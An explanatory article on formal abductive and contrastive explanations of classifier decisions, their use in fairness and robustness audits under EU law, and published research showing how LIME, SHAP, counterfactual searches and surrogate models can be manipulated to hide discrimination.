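# Formal explanations of AI decisions and what they can show about fairness and robustness

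## What is a formal explanation of a model's decision?

A formal explanation of a machine-learning model's decision is a set of input features, together with a proof of how they affect the decision. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose values can be changed to overturn the decision while the other features stay the same. Both are minimal, meaning that removing any one feature leaves a set without the required property.

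*Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) dates the field to 2018 and 2019, when researchers began to look for an alternative to heuristic explanations. Heuristic methods such as LIME and SHAP use samples of a model's behaviour to estimate how much each feature matters, without guarantees. Researchers now also propose using formal explanations to audit models for fairness and robustness. Most of the results concern small neural networks and classifiers for tabular data, such as credit records or admissions files. They do not extend to the large models behind today's chatbots.

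### A rule for admitting students

A *feature* is one item of a model's input, such as an applicant's exam result. Feature number i has a value xᵢ from a fixed set Dᵢ of possible values. A *classifier* is a function

κ : D₁ × … × Dₘ → K

that assigns one class from the set K, for example "admit" or "refuse", to every possible combination of values of its m features. The definition ignores the machinery inside. A decision tree and a neural network that return the same class on every input are the same classifier, and their decisions have the same formal explanations.

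A *protected feature* is one on which a decision should not depend. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) gives gender, ethnicity and zip code as examples. Formally, the protected features are any subset P ⊆ {1, …, m} of the features that someone outside the model chooses.

Darwiche and Hirth also supply the example that runs through this section, a classifier for college admission with four yes/no features. E means that the applicant passed the entrance exam, F that this is a first application, G that the applicant has a high grade point average (GPA), and W that the applicant has work experience. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the classifier admits an applicant exactly when

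E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W)

is true. So everyone must pass the exam, and must also have applied before, have a high GPA or have worked. Of the 16 possible applicants the rule admits seven. The classifier began as a Bayesian network, a model that computes a probability of admission and compares it with a threshold. Darwiche and Hirth used an existing algorithm to translate it into a decision diagram that makes the same decision on every input, so the formula is an exact copy of the classifier's behaviour and involves no approximation.

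One applicant, Greg, passed the exam, has applied before, does not have a high GPA and has work experience, or in symbols (E, ¬F, ¬G, W). The rule admits him.

### Answers to "why?" and "why not?"

Write v for the input in question and c for its class, so that κ(v) = c. A set X of features is sufficient for the decision if

∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ X) → κ(x) = c

or, in words, if every input that agrees with v on the features in X gets the same class as v. An *abductive explanation* is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient when any feature leaves it.

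Greg's decision has two abductive explanations. One is {E, ¬F}: he passed the exam and has applied before. Four possible applicants share those two facts, one for each combination of GPA and work experience, and the rule admits all four. The other is {E, W}: he passed the exam and has worked. Again the rule admits all four applicants who match. Neither set can shrink. Passing the exam is not enough alone, since the rule refuses a first-time applicant with a low GPA and no work experience, and nothing is enough without the exam. (Strictly, these are sets of features, {E, F} and {E, W}. Writing ¬F just records the value that Greg has.)

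Greg's GPA appears in neither set. The pair {E, G} would also guarantee admission, but Greg does not have a high GPA, and an explanation may only use facts that are true of the person. Another applicant, Susan, is also admitted, but for a different reason. She passed the exam and has a high GPA, but she is applying for the first time and has never worked. Her only abductive explanation is {E, G}.

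"Minimal" here means that no feature is redundant, which is a weaker condition than having the fewest features possible. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) uses a different admission rule with the same four features. Under that rule, the decision for an applicant with all four features in their favour has three abductive explanations. One consists of work experience and a high GPA. The other two have three features each, but they are also minimal because none of their features can be dropped.

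Even a model simple enough to read can need a formal explanation. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a small decision tree for tic-tac-toe positions. For one input, the path from the root of the tree to the answer tests all five features, but the values of two of them guarantee the answer, whatever values the other three take. Someone who read the path as the explanation would count three irrelevant features as reasons.

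Contrastive explanations swap "every" for "some". A set Y of features can change the decision if

∃x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∉ Y) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c

or, in words, if some input that differs from v only on features in Y gets a different class. A *contrastive explanation* is such a set from which no feature can go. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, describe it as the answer to a "why not?" question: why did the classifier not return some other class?

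To find Greg's contrastive explanations, we can change his features one at a time and then in pairs. If only E changes, Greg has failed the exam and the rule refuses him, so {E} is a contrastive explanation. If only F changes, he is a first-time applicant, but his work experience still gets him in. If only W changes, he has no work experience, but his earlier application still gets him in. Changing G can only help him. Any larger set that contains E is not minimal, so the remaining pairs come from F, W and G. Changing F and W together makes him a first-time applicant with a low GPA and no work experience, whom the rule refuses, so {F, W} is also a contrastive explanation. If G changes along with only one of F and W, the rule still admits him, so there are no other contrastive explanations.

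The word "some" in the definition matters when features have more than two values, because a contrastive explanation guarantees only that at least one change to the listed features overturns the decision, not that every change does. Marques-Silva explains a toy classifier that decides whether an animal is a dolphin from its gills, teeth, beak and length, where length can be 3, 4 or 5. One animal of length 5 is classified as a dolphin, and its length alone is a contrastive explanation. Changing the length to 4 overturns the decision, but changing it to 3 does not.

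### How each kind of explanation determines the other

Written as sets of features, the abductive explanations for Greg are {E, F} and {E, W}, and the contrastive ones are {E} and {F, W}. Each list completely determines the other through minimal hitting sets. A *hitting set* for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being a hitting set. A hitting set for {E} and {F, W} must contain E and at least one of F and W, so the minimal ones are {E, F} and {E, W}, which are exactly the abductive explanations. In the other direction, a hitting set for {E, F} and {E, W} must contain E or both F and W, so the minimal ones are {E} and {F, W}, the contrastive explanations.

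Ignatiev and colleagues proved in their 2020 paper that this is always true. Every abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, and every contrastive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the abductive ones. This is called hitting-set duality. Their proof uses a theorem about inconsistent sets of formulas, but there is a short direct argument. Suppose a set X of fixed features shares no feature with some contrastive explanation Y. Then some change to the features in Y changes the decision while X stays fixed, so X is not sufficient. Conversely, suppose X is not sufficient. Then some input agrees with v on X but gets a different class. Changing the features on which that input differs from v can change the decision, so those features include a contrastive explanation, and it shares no feature with X. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the sets that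 hit every contrastive explanation, so the minimal sufficient sets, which are the abductive explanations, are the minimal hitting sets. The same argument with the roles exchanged proves the reverse.

A single formula can represent both the abductive and the contrastive explanations. Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason for a decision as the disjunction of all its abductive explanations, which for Greg simplifies to E ∧ (¬F ∨ W). Expanding this into an "or" of "ands" gives (E ∧ ¬F) ∨ (E ∧ W), whose two parts are the abductive explanations. The unexpanded formula is an "and" of "ors" whose two parts, E and (¬F ∨ W), correspond to the contrastive explanations. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) calls such parts "necessary reasons" because the decision relies on each of them.

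It follows that a feature belongs to some abductive explanation if and only if it belongs to some contrastive one. Greg's GPA is absent from one list, so it must also be absent from the other, and it is irrelevant to his decision in both senses. It also follows that if a contrastive explanation contains only one feature, as {E} does, every abductive explanation contains that feature.

The duality is also useful in practice, because a program can use explanations of one kind to find explanations of the other. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) credits it with making efficient enumeration possible. In 2020 Ignatiev and colleagues used it to list every explanation of every decision on six tabular datasets, including loan and criminal-justice records. The models were boosted trees, which add up the votes of many small decision trees, here 50 per class. The average number of abductive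 explanations per decision ranged from 1.8 on the Lending dataset to 59.2 on the German dataset. The average number of contrastive explanations was higher on all six, ranging from 2.0 to 66.8. A decision therefore usually has several explanations, even when a person is given only one.

### The deletion algorithm

With four yes/no features, a person can check all 16 inputs by hand. Each additional yes/no feature doubles the number of inputs, so for realistic models a *solver* does the checking. A solver is a program that finds values satisfying a logical formula or proves that none exist. SAT solvers handle true/false variables, and SMT solvers also handle arithmetic.

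To find one abductive explanation, begin with every feature fixed at its actual value. Free one feature, and ask the solver whether the decision can now change. If it can, the feature was needed, so fix it again. If it cannot, leave the feature free for good. Then move to the next feature, and stop after the last. What is still fixed at the end is an abductive explanation. Here is the run for Greg in the order E, F, G, W:

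| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Can the decision change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | ¬F, ¬G, W | Yes: the rule refuses him if he fails the exam | Restore E |
| F | E, ¬G, W | No | Leave F free |
| G | E, W | No | Leave G free |
| W | E | Yes: the rule refuses a first-time applicant with a low GPA and no work experience | Restore W |

The outcome is {E, W}. Behind each row stands one query, which joins the fixed values to the negation of the decision. In the row for F it is

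E ∧ ¬G ∧ W ∧ ¬[E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W)]

Since E and W are true, the expression in square brackets is true whatever F is. Its negation is therefore false, so no values satisfy the whole formula. The solver reports this, which proves that F can safely be removed. If the solver finds satisfying values, they describe a specific applicant whom the rule refuses.

Suppose the same procedure runs in the order E, W, G, F. E stays, as before. W is dropped because ¬F is still fixed, and with E, an earlier application is enough for Greg to be admitted. G is dropped too. When the algorithm reaches F, only E is fixed besides it, so freeing F could change the decision. F therefore stays, and the explanation is {E, ¬F}. The algorithm drops whichever of F and W it tries first, because the other is still fixed, and keeps the one it tries last. Both explanations are correct. The choice between "because you have worked"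 and "because you have applied before" depends on the order in which somebody listed the features, not on the rule or Greg's file.

One pass through the features is enough because, if a set of fixed features does not guarantee the decision, no subset of it does either. A feature that the algorithm had to restore while many others were fixed therefore cannot become redundant later, when fewer are. So a model with m features needs m calls to the solver.

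*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) brought this algorithm to machine learning. Marques-Silva traces the algorithm to earlier work by Leslie Valiant and notes that some authors find it implicit in nineteenth-century texts. A reversed version finds contrastive explanations. It starts with every feature free and fixes them one at a time, keeping each one fixed if the decision can still change. For Greg, in the order E, F, G, W, this fixes E and G and leaves {F, W} as the contrastive explanation.

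Finding an abductive explanation with the fewest possible features is harder, and can take exponentially many solver calls in the worst case. The 2018 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues gives an algorithm that guesses which features to fix, starting with the empty set rather than the full set. The solver then looks for an input that matches the original on those features but gets a different class. For Greg, it might first find an applicant who differs from him only on E, having failed the exam, so any explanation must contain E. The next guess is {E}. The solver might then find an applicant who passed the exam but differs from Greg on F and W, so any explanation must also contain F or W. The next guess might be {E, F}, which has no counterexample, so the algorithm stops. By then it has collected {E} and {F, W}, Greg's contrastive explanations, and found their smallest hitting set.

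### Where the idea came from

The logic of formal explanation comes from work on diagnosing faulty devices. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) considered a device whose observed behaviour conflicts with its design, and looked for the components whose failure would explain the conflict. His theory uses hitting-set duality to relate groups of components that cannot all be working to minimal sets of faults that would explain the observation. Marques-Silva applies this to classifiers by treating each feature as a component, taking "working" to mean "keeps its actual value", and supposing that the observed class differs from the real one. The groups that cannot all be working are then the abductive explanations, and the diagnoses are the contrastive ones. He admits that this translation is somewhat artificial. Two teams independently brought formal explanation to machine-learning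 models. In 2018 Shih, Choi and Darwiche, at the University of California, Los Angeles, compiled Bayesian network classifiers into decision diagrams and read explanations off the diagrams. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva objected that the compiled diagram can grow exponentially large and that the method covers only one family of models. Their own method, published at the AAAI conference in 2019, works directly on any model that can be written as constraints for a solver, and they tested it on neural networks. Their term "abductive explanation" refers to abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it.

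Because the idea has two origins, it has several names. Shih and colleagues called their explanations prime-implicant explanations, or PI-explanations. An implicant of a formula is a set of values that makes it true, and a prime implicant is an implicant from which no value can be removed without losing that guarantee. The admission rule has three prime implicants, (E ∧ ¬F), (E ∧ G) and (E ∧ W), and the two that match Greg's values are his abductive explanations. Darwiche and Hirth renamed PI-explanations sufficient reasons. According to Marques-Silva's 2024 survey, the two approaches are equivalent, though he prefers the terms of abduction because they extend more easily beyond true/false features. He also extends the definitions to models that output a number, by counting two outputs as the same when they differ by no more than a chosen amount.

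### What "formal" guarantees

A formal explanation holds for every input it covers. If {E, W} is an abductive explanation, the rule accepts every applicant who has passed the exam and worked, among all those the four features can describe. This guarantee does not depend on how common such applicants are or whether any appeared in the training data. The heuristic method Anchors also returns a set of features but aims for a weaker guarantee. Shih and colleagues describe an anchor as a set of feature values that is highly likely to preserve the decision when the remaining features vary according to some probability distribution, whereas for an abductive explanation that probability is 1.

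The usefulness of such a statement depends on which inputs it covers. The definitions above cover every combination of feature values, including combinations that could never occur. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026) addresses this problem. Other versions cover only inputs within a set distance of the one being explained. The proof is also about the formula given to the solver, so it applies to the deployed system only if the formula and the system give the same output for every input.

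Even a perfect proof establishes facts only about the model. {E, W} explains Greg's admission under the rule, but this is no evidence that the exam measures ability, that people who have worked make better students, or that a university should care about either. A contrastive explanation is also not advice. {F, W} is correct, but it describes a change to Greg's data that he could not bring about, because he cannot become a first-time applicant again.

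An experiment in a 2020 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues shows that an explanation can be provably correct yet have nothing to do with the shape of the digit being classified. They trained a boosted-tree model to tell real images of handwritten digits from fakes generated by a neural network, and it classified 80% of the test images correctly. They then listed the contrastive explanations for its classification of a genuine 6 as real. Some of these consisted of a single pixel near the edge of the image, and changing that pixel to another shade of grey was enough to change the classification to "fake". The generator tended to leave a few grey pixels around the edge, which real digits seldom have, and the model had learned to treat them as a sign of a fake.

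## Why is explaining a decision linked to checking its fairness and robustness?

Explaining a decision, checking its fairness and checking its robustness are logically similar tasks. In each, a solver looks for a permitted change to the input that would alter the decision, and the tasks differ only in which changes they permit. They are also linked in practice, because people often want reasons for a decision so that they can contest discrimination or error. EU law gives them a right to an explanation for this purpose.

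### One query with different permitted changes

Ignatiev, Cooper and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning?*, bring robustness and fairness under one definition. They attach to each input z a *neighbourhood* f(z), which is a set of inputs to compare with z. A classifier κ is robust with respect to f if

∀z, ∀z′ ∈ f(z): κ(z) = κ(z′)

or, in words, if every input gets the same class as all its neighbours. What this means depends on the choice of f. For ordinary robustness, the neighbours of z are the inputs within some distance ε of it, and a neighbour with a different class is an *adversarial example*. For fairness, the neighbours of z are the inputs with the same unprotected features as z and any values at all for the protected ones. The formula then expresses *fairness through unawareness*, the requirement that two inputs that agree on all unprotected features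 get the same decision.

Explanations fit the pattern too. To test whether a set X of features is sufficient for a decision, take as neighbours all the inputs that agree with z on X. For a single input v of class c, with P as the set of protected features, the solver's three queries are:

| Task | Query |
|---|---|
| Robustness | ∃x: distance(x, v) ≤ ε ∧ κ(x) ≠ c |
| Fairness | ∃x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∉ P) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c |
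| Explanation | ∃x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ X) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c |

The fairness and explanation queries differ only in which features stay fixed, so they are the same query when X contains all the unprotected features and nothing else. An auditor can therefore check whether a decision depends on gender by testing whether the person's other features are sufficient to guarantee that decision.

Ignatiev and colleagues also give an example small enough to check by hand. A bank refuses a loan to anyone who is unemployed or a woman, and an unemployed woman applies. Gender is the protected feature. Let the distance between two applicants be the number of features on which they differ, and let ε be 1. Only an employed man can get a loan under this rule, so each query comes down to whether he is among the inputs it covers:

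| Query about the unemployed woman | Other applicants it covers | Can the decision change? |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness at distance 1 | Unemployed man, employed woman | No |
| Fairness | Unemployed man | No |
| Is {employment} sufficient? | Unemployed man | No |
| Is {gender} sufficient? | Employed woman | No |
| Is the empty set sufficient? | All three | Yes: the employed man gets a loan |

The decision passes the robustness and fairness checks, and it has two abductive explanations, {employment} and {gender}. The bank would have refused a man in the applicant's position, but it also refuses every woman.

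The bank also refuses an employed woman, but the results are different for her. The employed man, whom the bank accepts, differs from her only in gender. He is therefore an adversarial example at distance 1, and the decision fails the fairness check. Since he is employed too, {employment} is not sufficient for her refusal. Her only abductive explanation is {gender}.

Explaining a decision takes more queries than checking its robustness or fairness, although the queries have the same form. In a robustness or fairness check, the auditor chooses ε or P in advance and the solver answers one query. An explanation also requires finding a suitable X, and the deletion algorithm needs one query per feature to do this.

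Fairness and robustness also differ in that a useful classifier can be fair on every input but not robust on every input. Changing one feature at a time can turn any applicant into any other, so a classifier that is robust at distance 1 on every input must give every applicant the same decision. Auditors therefore usually check *local robustness*, the absence of adversarial examples near one given input. Fairness through unawareness only requires that the decision stay the same when protected features such as gender change, and those changes alone cannot turn any applicant into any other. For example, a bank that refused everyone who was unemployed and nobody else would treat men and women with the same employment status alike, but it would still make different decisions about different people. It therefore makes sense to use a solver to check whether a whole model satisfies this kind of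 fairness.

With numerical features, a robustness check and an explanation can cover quite different inputs, because the check allows small changes to every feature while the explanation allows changes of any size to the features it leaves out. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, use a classifier that returns class 1 when 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and class 0 otherwise. It assigns class 1 to the input (1, 1, 1). If a robustness check allows changes whose sizes add up to at most 1, raising x₁ to 2 produces an adversarial example. Changing only x₂ and x₃ does not, because their sum can reach at most 3 while 4x₁ stays at 4. An abductive explanation that left out x₂, however, would have to hold for every value of x₂, and raising x₂ to 4 changes the class. The same is true of x₃, so the only abductive explanation contains all three features.

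### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it permits such a decision, the person usually has a right to contest it. Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Whether this gave them a right to an explanation was still debatable in 2023 (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, *Recommendations for Bias Mitigation Methods*).

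In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union linked explaining a decision to checking it. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it gave her a score that suggested very good credit. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was wrong.

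The Court of Justice held that the customer could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company cannot comply by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the computation. The Court added that it might be enough to tell the customer how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result.

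That suggestion is close to a contrastive explanation, which is a set of features that can overturn a decision if they are changed. A contrastive explanation does not include how large the change must be, so the company would have to add that, for example by reporting the changed input that the solver found.

The AI Act adds a second right to an explanation, described in *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, which gives the law as amended in July 2026. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to essential services. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where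 other EU law does not already provide it. The GDPR right concerns fully automated decisions, so the AI Act probably mainly extends the right to decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system.

It is less clear when anyone can use this right. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the AI Act to postpone most of the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are regulated products or parts of them. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so according to the text it has applied since 2 August 2026, the date that the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives for the Act's general application. However, the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk.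 The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates, unless the design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. These provisions suggest that few people, if any, will be able to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

The postponed rules also include the duties on bias and robustness. Under Article 10, the provider of a high-risk system must have practices to detect, prevent and correct biases in its data that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. This duty covers data, whereas the fairness query above tests a finished model. Ignatiev and colleagues propose a separate test for data that looks for records that agree on every unprotected feature but differ in both a protected feature and the outcome.

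To look for bias, a company may need to know the race or religion of real people, and the GDPR strictly limits the use of such data. A new Article 4a, in force since July 2026, lets companies process it when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and requires them to delete it afterwards. The fairness query doesn't need these records, because the solver uses only the model and the list of values that the protected feature can take. The query works only if the protected feature is one of the model's inputs.

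The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act uses "robustness" to mean resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity and requires providers to take measures against them "where appropriate". It doesn't set a distance within which a decision must stay the same, or require proof that adversarial examples are absent. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness, so more precise tests may follow.

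None of these texts requires an explanation with a guarantee. The legal standards mostly concern whether a person can understand and use the explanation. The phrase "actually applied" comes closest to requiring proof, because it rules out an explanation that misdescribes the model. A formal explanation would be one way to avoid misdescribing it, but the Court did not prescribe a method. The Austrian court had also asked whether the information must be full enough for the customer to check that the decision was based on it, and the Court's answer includes no such test. A company could therefore satisfy the law with a correct explanation that nobody has proved. Even a proved explanation could fall short if it were too hard to understand, for example because it listed forty features.

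### Do explanations make decisions fairer?

Many people expect explanations to help against discrimination. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without explanations consumers cannot challenge "unfair, discriminatory, or erroneous decisions". Waller and colleagues recommend explainable AI for a different reason. They argue that fairness depends on context and culture, so no single metric can capture it, and people should look at a system's reasoning and judge its fairness for themselves. They acknowledge that people may find this difficult, and that few researchers have used explanations for this purpose.

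The main challenge to claims that explanations benefit fairness comes from Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*. They reviewed 175 articles and identified seven typical claims of this kind. They found that the claims were often vague, unclear about what fairness requires, or poorly matched to what the explanation methods could do. They ask researchers who make such a claim to specify the explanation method, the kind of fairness, how the method helps with that kind of fairness, and who benefits.

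For formal explanation, some of these answers can be precise. The method is a solver query, the kind of fairness is fairness through unawareness, and a shared formula links them. This avoids much of the vagueness that Deck and colleagues criticise, but the resulting claim is far narrower than "explanations make AI fair". It does not extend to *group fairness*, which compares rates across groups and may require, for example, equal approval rates. Waller and colleagues note that treating similar people alike can conflict with group fairness. For instance, a system that refuses a set of similar people who are all women treats them alike but can still fail on group fairness.

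Suppose the bank in the loan example stops using gender and refuses only the unemployed. If 10% of the men who apply and 40% of the women are unemployed, the bank refuses women four times as often as men. Yet changing an applicant's gender never changes the decision, and each refusal has only one abductive explanation, {employment}. These explanations correctly show that gender plays no direct part in the decisions, but they don't establish whether the difference in refusal rates is fair or whether the bank should use employment at all.

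A refused applicant would not learn of the difference, because each explanation concerns one person. In the Austrian case, the expert appointed by the referring court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to supply the customer's own data, the formula behind her score, and a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information against other cases. Such a list may contain other people's personal data. The Court of Justice ruled that a company that objects on that ground must give the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

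## Can ordinary explanation methods be trusted in an audit?

Heuristic methods such as LIME, SHAP and Anchors can help an auditor find discrimination, but they cannot prove its absence, because they generalise from a sample of inputs. Researchers have built models that discriminate in ways these samples do not reveal, and have used solvers to measure how often heuristic explanations are wrong. Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2023 and uses tabular data about crime, credit and income.

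### How the three methods work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a decision by fitting a simpler model to the classifier's behaviour near the input. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the classifier on each, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a linear formula with a limited number of features to the results and reports the coefficients as the importance of those features. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear formula if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the input. The explanation also depends on which copies LIME happens to draw. They thought LIME fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies sources of uncertainty in LIME and argues that users should not overlook them. Even if race has a coefficient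 of zero in the fitted formula, changing it could still change the classifier's decision.

SHAP divides the credit for a decision among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players. The calculation starts with the model's average output over all inputs, then reveals the person's features one at a time and records how much each one moves the average. Because the order affects the size of each move, a feature's Shapley value is its average move over all possible orders. In the college admission example, if all 16 possible applicants are equally likely, the average starts at 7/16, or 0.44, because the rule admits seven of them. For the applicant Greg, passing the exam adds 0.47, his earlier application and his work experience add 0.06 each, and his low GPA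 subtracts 0.03, for a total of 1, which stands for admission. Lundberg and Lee showed that these are the only scores of this additive kind with three desirable properties, one of which is that the scores add up to the model's output. Exact values are hard to compute, however, so SHAP usually estimates them from samples, often assuming that the features are independent. Even exact values do not establish which features could change the decision. Greg's GPA gets a score although it appears in none of his abductive or contrastive explanations.

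Anchors comes closest to an abductive explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, build a rule, such as "the review contains the words *not* and *bad*", by starting with an empty rule and repeatedly adding the condition that seems to help most. The program stops when

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

where prec(A) is the share of inputs matching rule A that get the same class as the original, τ is usually 0.95, and δ is a small chance of error. The rule can therefore have exceptions, even among the kinds of input that the program samples. Suppose that one ethnic group makes up 3% of the inputs matching a rule, and that the model approves everyone else but refuses all of that group. A rule that leaves out ethnicity would still have a precision of 97% and would count as an anchor.

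### Hiding discrimination from LIME and SHAP

A dishonest company can exploit the way these methods choose their samples. LIME and SHAP alter features without regard to which combinations are realistic, so they might create a 20-year-old who has spent 15 years in prison. The model's answers for people like this affect the explanation but never affect a real person. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, compared real criminal records with LIME's altered copies and found that the two were easy to tell apart. They used this to build a classifier with two modes:

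e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is a model that discriminates and ψ is a harmless one. A third model, trained on real records and altered copies, selects f or ψ for each input. Decisions about real people come from f, while LIME and SHAP mostly receive outputs from ψ.

Slack and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets: COMPAS, with records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida; Communities and Crime, with data on 1,994 American communities; and German Credit, with 1,000 loan applicants. They made f as discriminatory as possible, so that it used only race on the first two datasets and only gender on the third. The harmless model used a single unrelated feature. The attack succeeded when that feature replaced race or gender as the most important one in the explanation:

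| Dataset | Attack on LIME succeeded | Attack on SHAP succeeded | Decisions still matching f in the SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

In the attack on LIME, the wrapped model made the same decisions as f for every real record in the test. In one COMPAS example, the coefficient of race went from −0.42 to exactly 0, and the weight shifted to the unrelated feature. The attack was less effective against SHAP. The wrapped model's decisions differed from f's on 9% to 25% of real records, so hiding the evidence of discrimination also removed some of the discrimination. When the harmless model used two unrelated features instead of one, the attack's success rate against SHAP fell to 67% on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime, because SHAP's scores for each decision must add up to a fixed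 total and tend to spread over several features.

The attack has weaknesses that an auditor could use. It fails when the detector cannot tell altered copies from real records, so more realistic sampling should help. A model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, although models built to fool SHAP sometimes fooled LIME. Research on defences continued with *SHLIME* (2025), which aimed to stop the same attack.

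The fairness query from the previous section is less exposed to this trick because it changes only the person's protected features. If the detector classifies the changed record as real, the discriminating model handles it and the decision flips. If the detector classifies it as fake, the harmless model handles it and the decision may stay the same, but the deployed model would treat that record the same way. The answer is correct in both cases, provided that the query covers the whole wrapped model, including the detector. For one decision and one yes/no protected feature, the auditor can change the feature and run the model again without using a solver.

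### Manipulated counterfactual explanations

Some auditors look instead at what people would have to change to get a better decision. A *counterfactual explanation* is an input close to the person's own that the model puts in the desired class. Unlike a contrastive explanation, it includes the new values. Its distance from the original input roughly measures how much effort the change would take. If women who are refused loans would have to change much more than men who are refused, the model may be unfair.

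Common programs find counterfactuals by *hill-climbing*, which means starting at the person's own data and improving the candidate in small steps until no small step helps. The search can therefore stop at a distant answer and miss a closer one. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained neural networks to exploit this. The search finds equally large changes for both groups when it starts from the data as recorded. If the company first secretly makes a small adjustment to the favoured group's data, the search finds a much smaller change for that group. In one loan example, the adjustment included adding half a year to a man's age.

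On the Communities and Crime dataset, the desired decision was a prediction of low violent crime, and the protected group was communities with a mostly Black population. With the most widely known search method, the average change needed to get that decision was 35.7 for these communities and 35.3 for the others, so the model looked fair. After the secret adjustment, the average for the others fell to 1.8, a twentyfold reduction. The model was 80.9% accurate, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary network. Three other search methods gave reductions of 2.3 to 4.5 times on the same data, and all four methods gave about twofold reductions on the German Credit dataset.

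After adjusting the data, Slack and colleagues still measured the distance to each counterfactual from the original data. Counterfactuals at an average distance of about 1.8 were therefore available to the favoured communities all along, and the ordinary search missed them. A solver that proves no closer counterfactual exists would not have missed them, and would have exposed the gap between the groups. Slack and colleagues call for explanations with this guarantee. Among the simpler defences they tried, adding random noise to the starting point cut the reduction in distance to a factor of 1.2, but the model trained under that condition was only 75.3% accurate.

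### Fairwashing

A company can also leave its model alone and show the auditor a different one. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use that word for promoting a false impression that a model is fair. They studied *surrogates*, which are simple models that imitate a complicated one so that people can understand it. Many surrogates imitate a model about equally well, and some of them look fairer than it is. Their program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of if-then rules that minimise

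(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

A higher β makes the search favour rules that look fair over rules that match the model. Unfairness here is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions.

The original models were random forests, which combine many decision trees. One predicted whether people in American census data earned more than $50,000 a year, and the difference between men and women was 13 percentage points. LaundryML found a surrogate that agreed with this model on 91% of people, with a difference of only 5.8 points. Aïvodji and colleagues also ran a separate auditing tool, which ranked gender second in importance in the original model and last in the surrogate. For a model that predicted reoffending, the racial difference was 17 points in the original and 8 in the surrogate, but the two agreed on only 75% of people.

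Explaining decisions one at a time made the deception easier. Aïvodji and colleagues took 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected and whose cases showed a clear gap between men and women with similar data. With β set to 0.9, LaundryML found a rule list for each woman that gave her the same decision and had no gap among the people similar to her.

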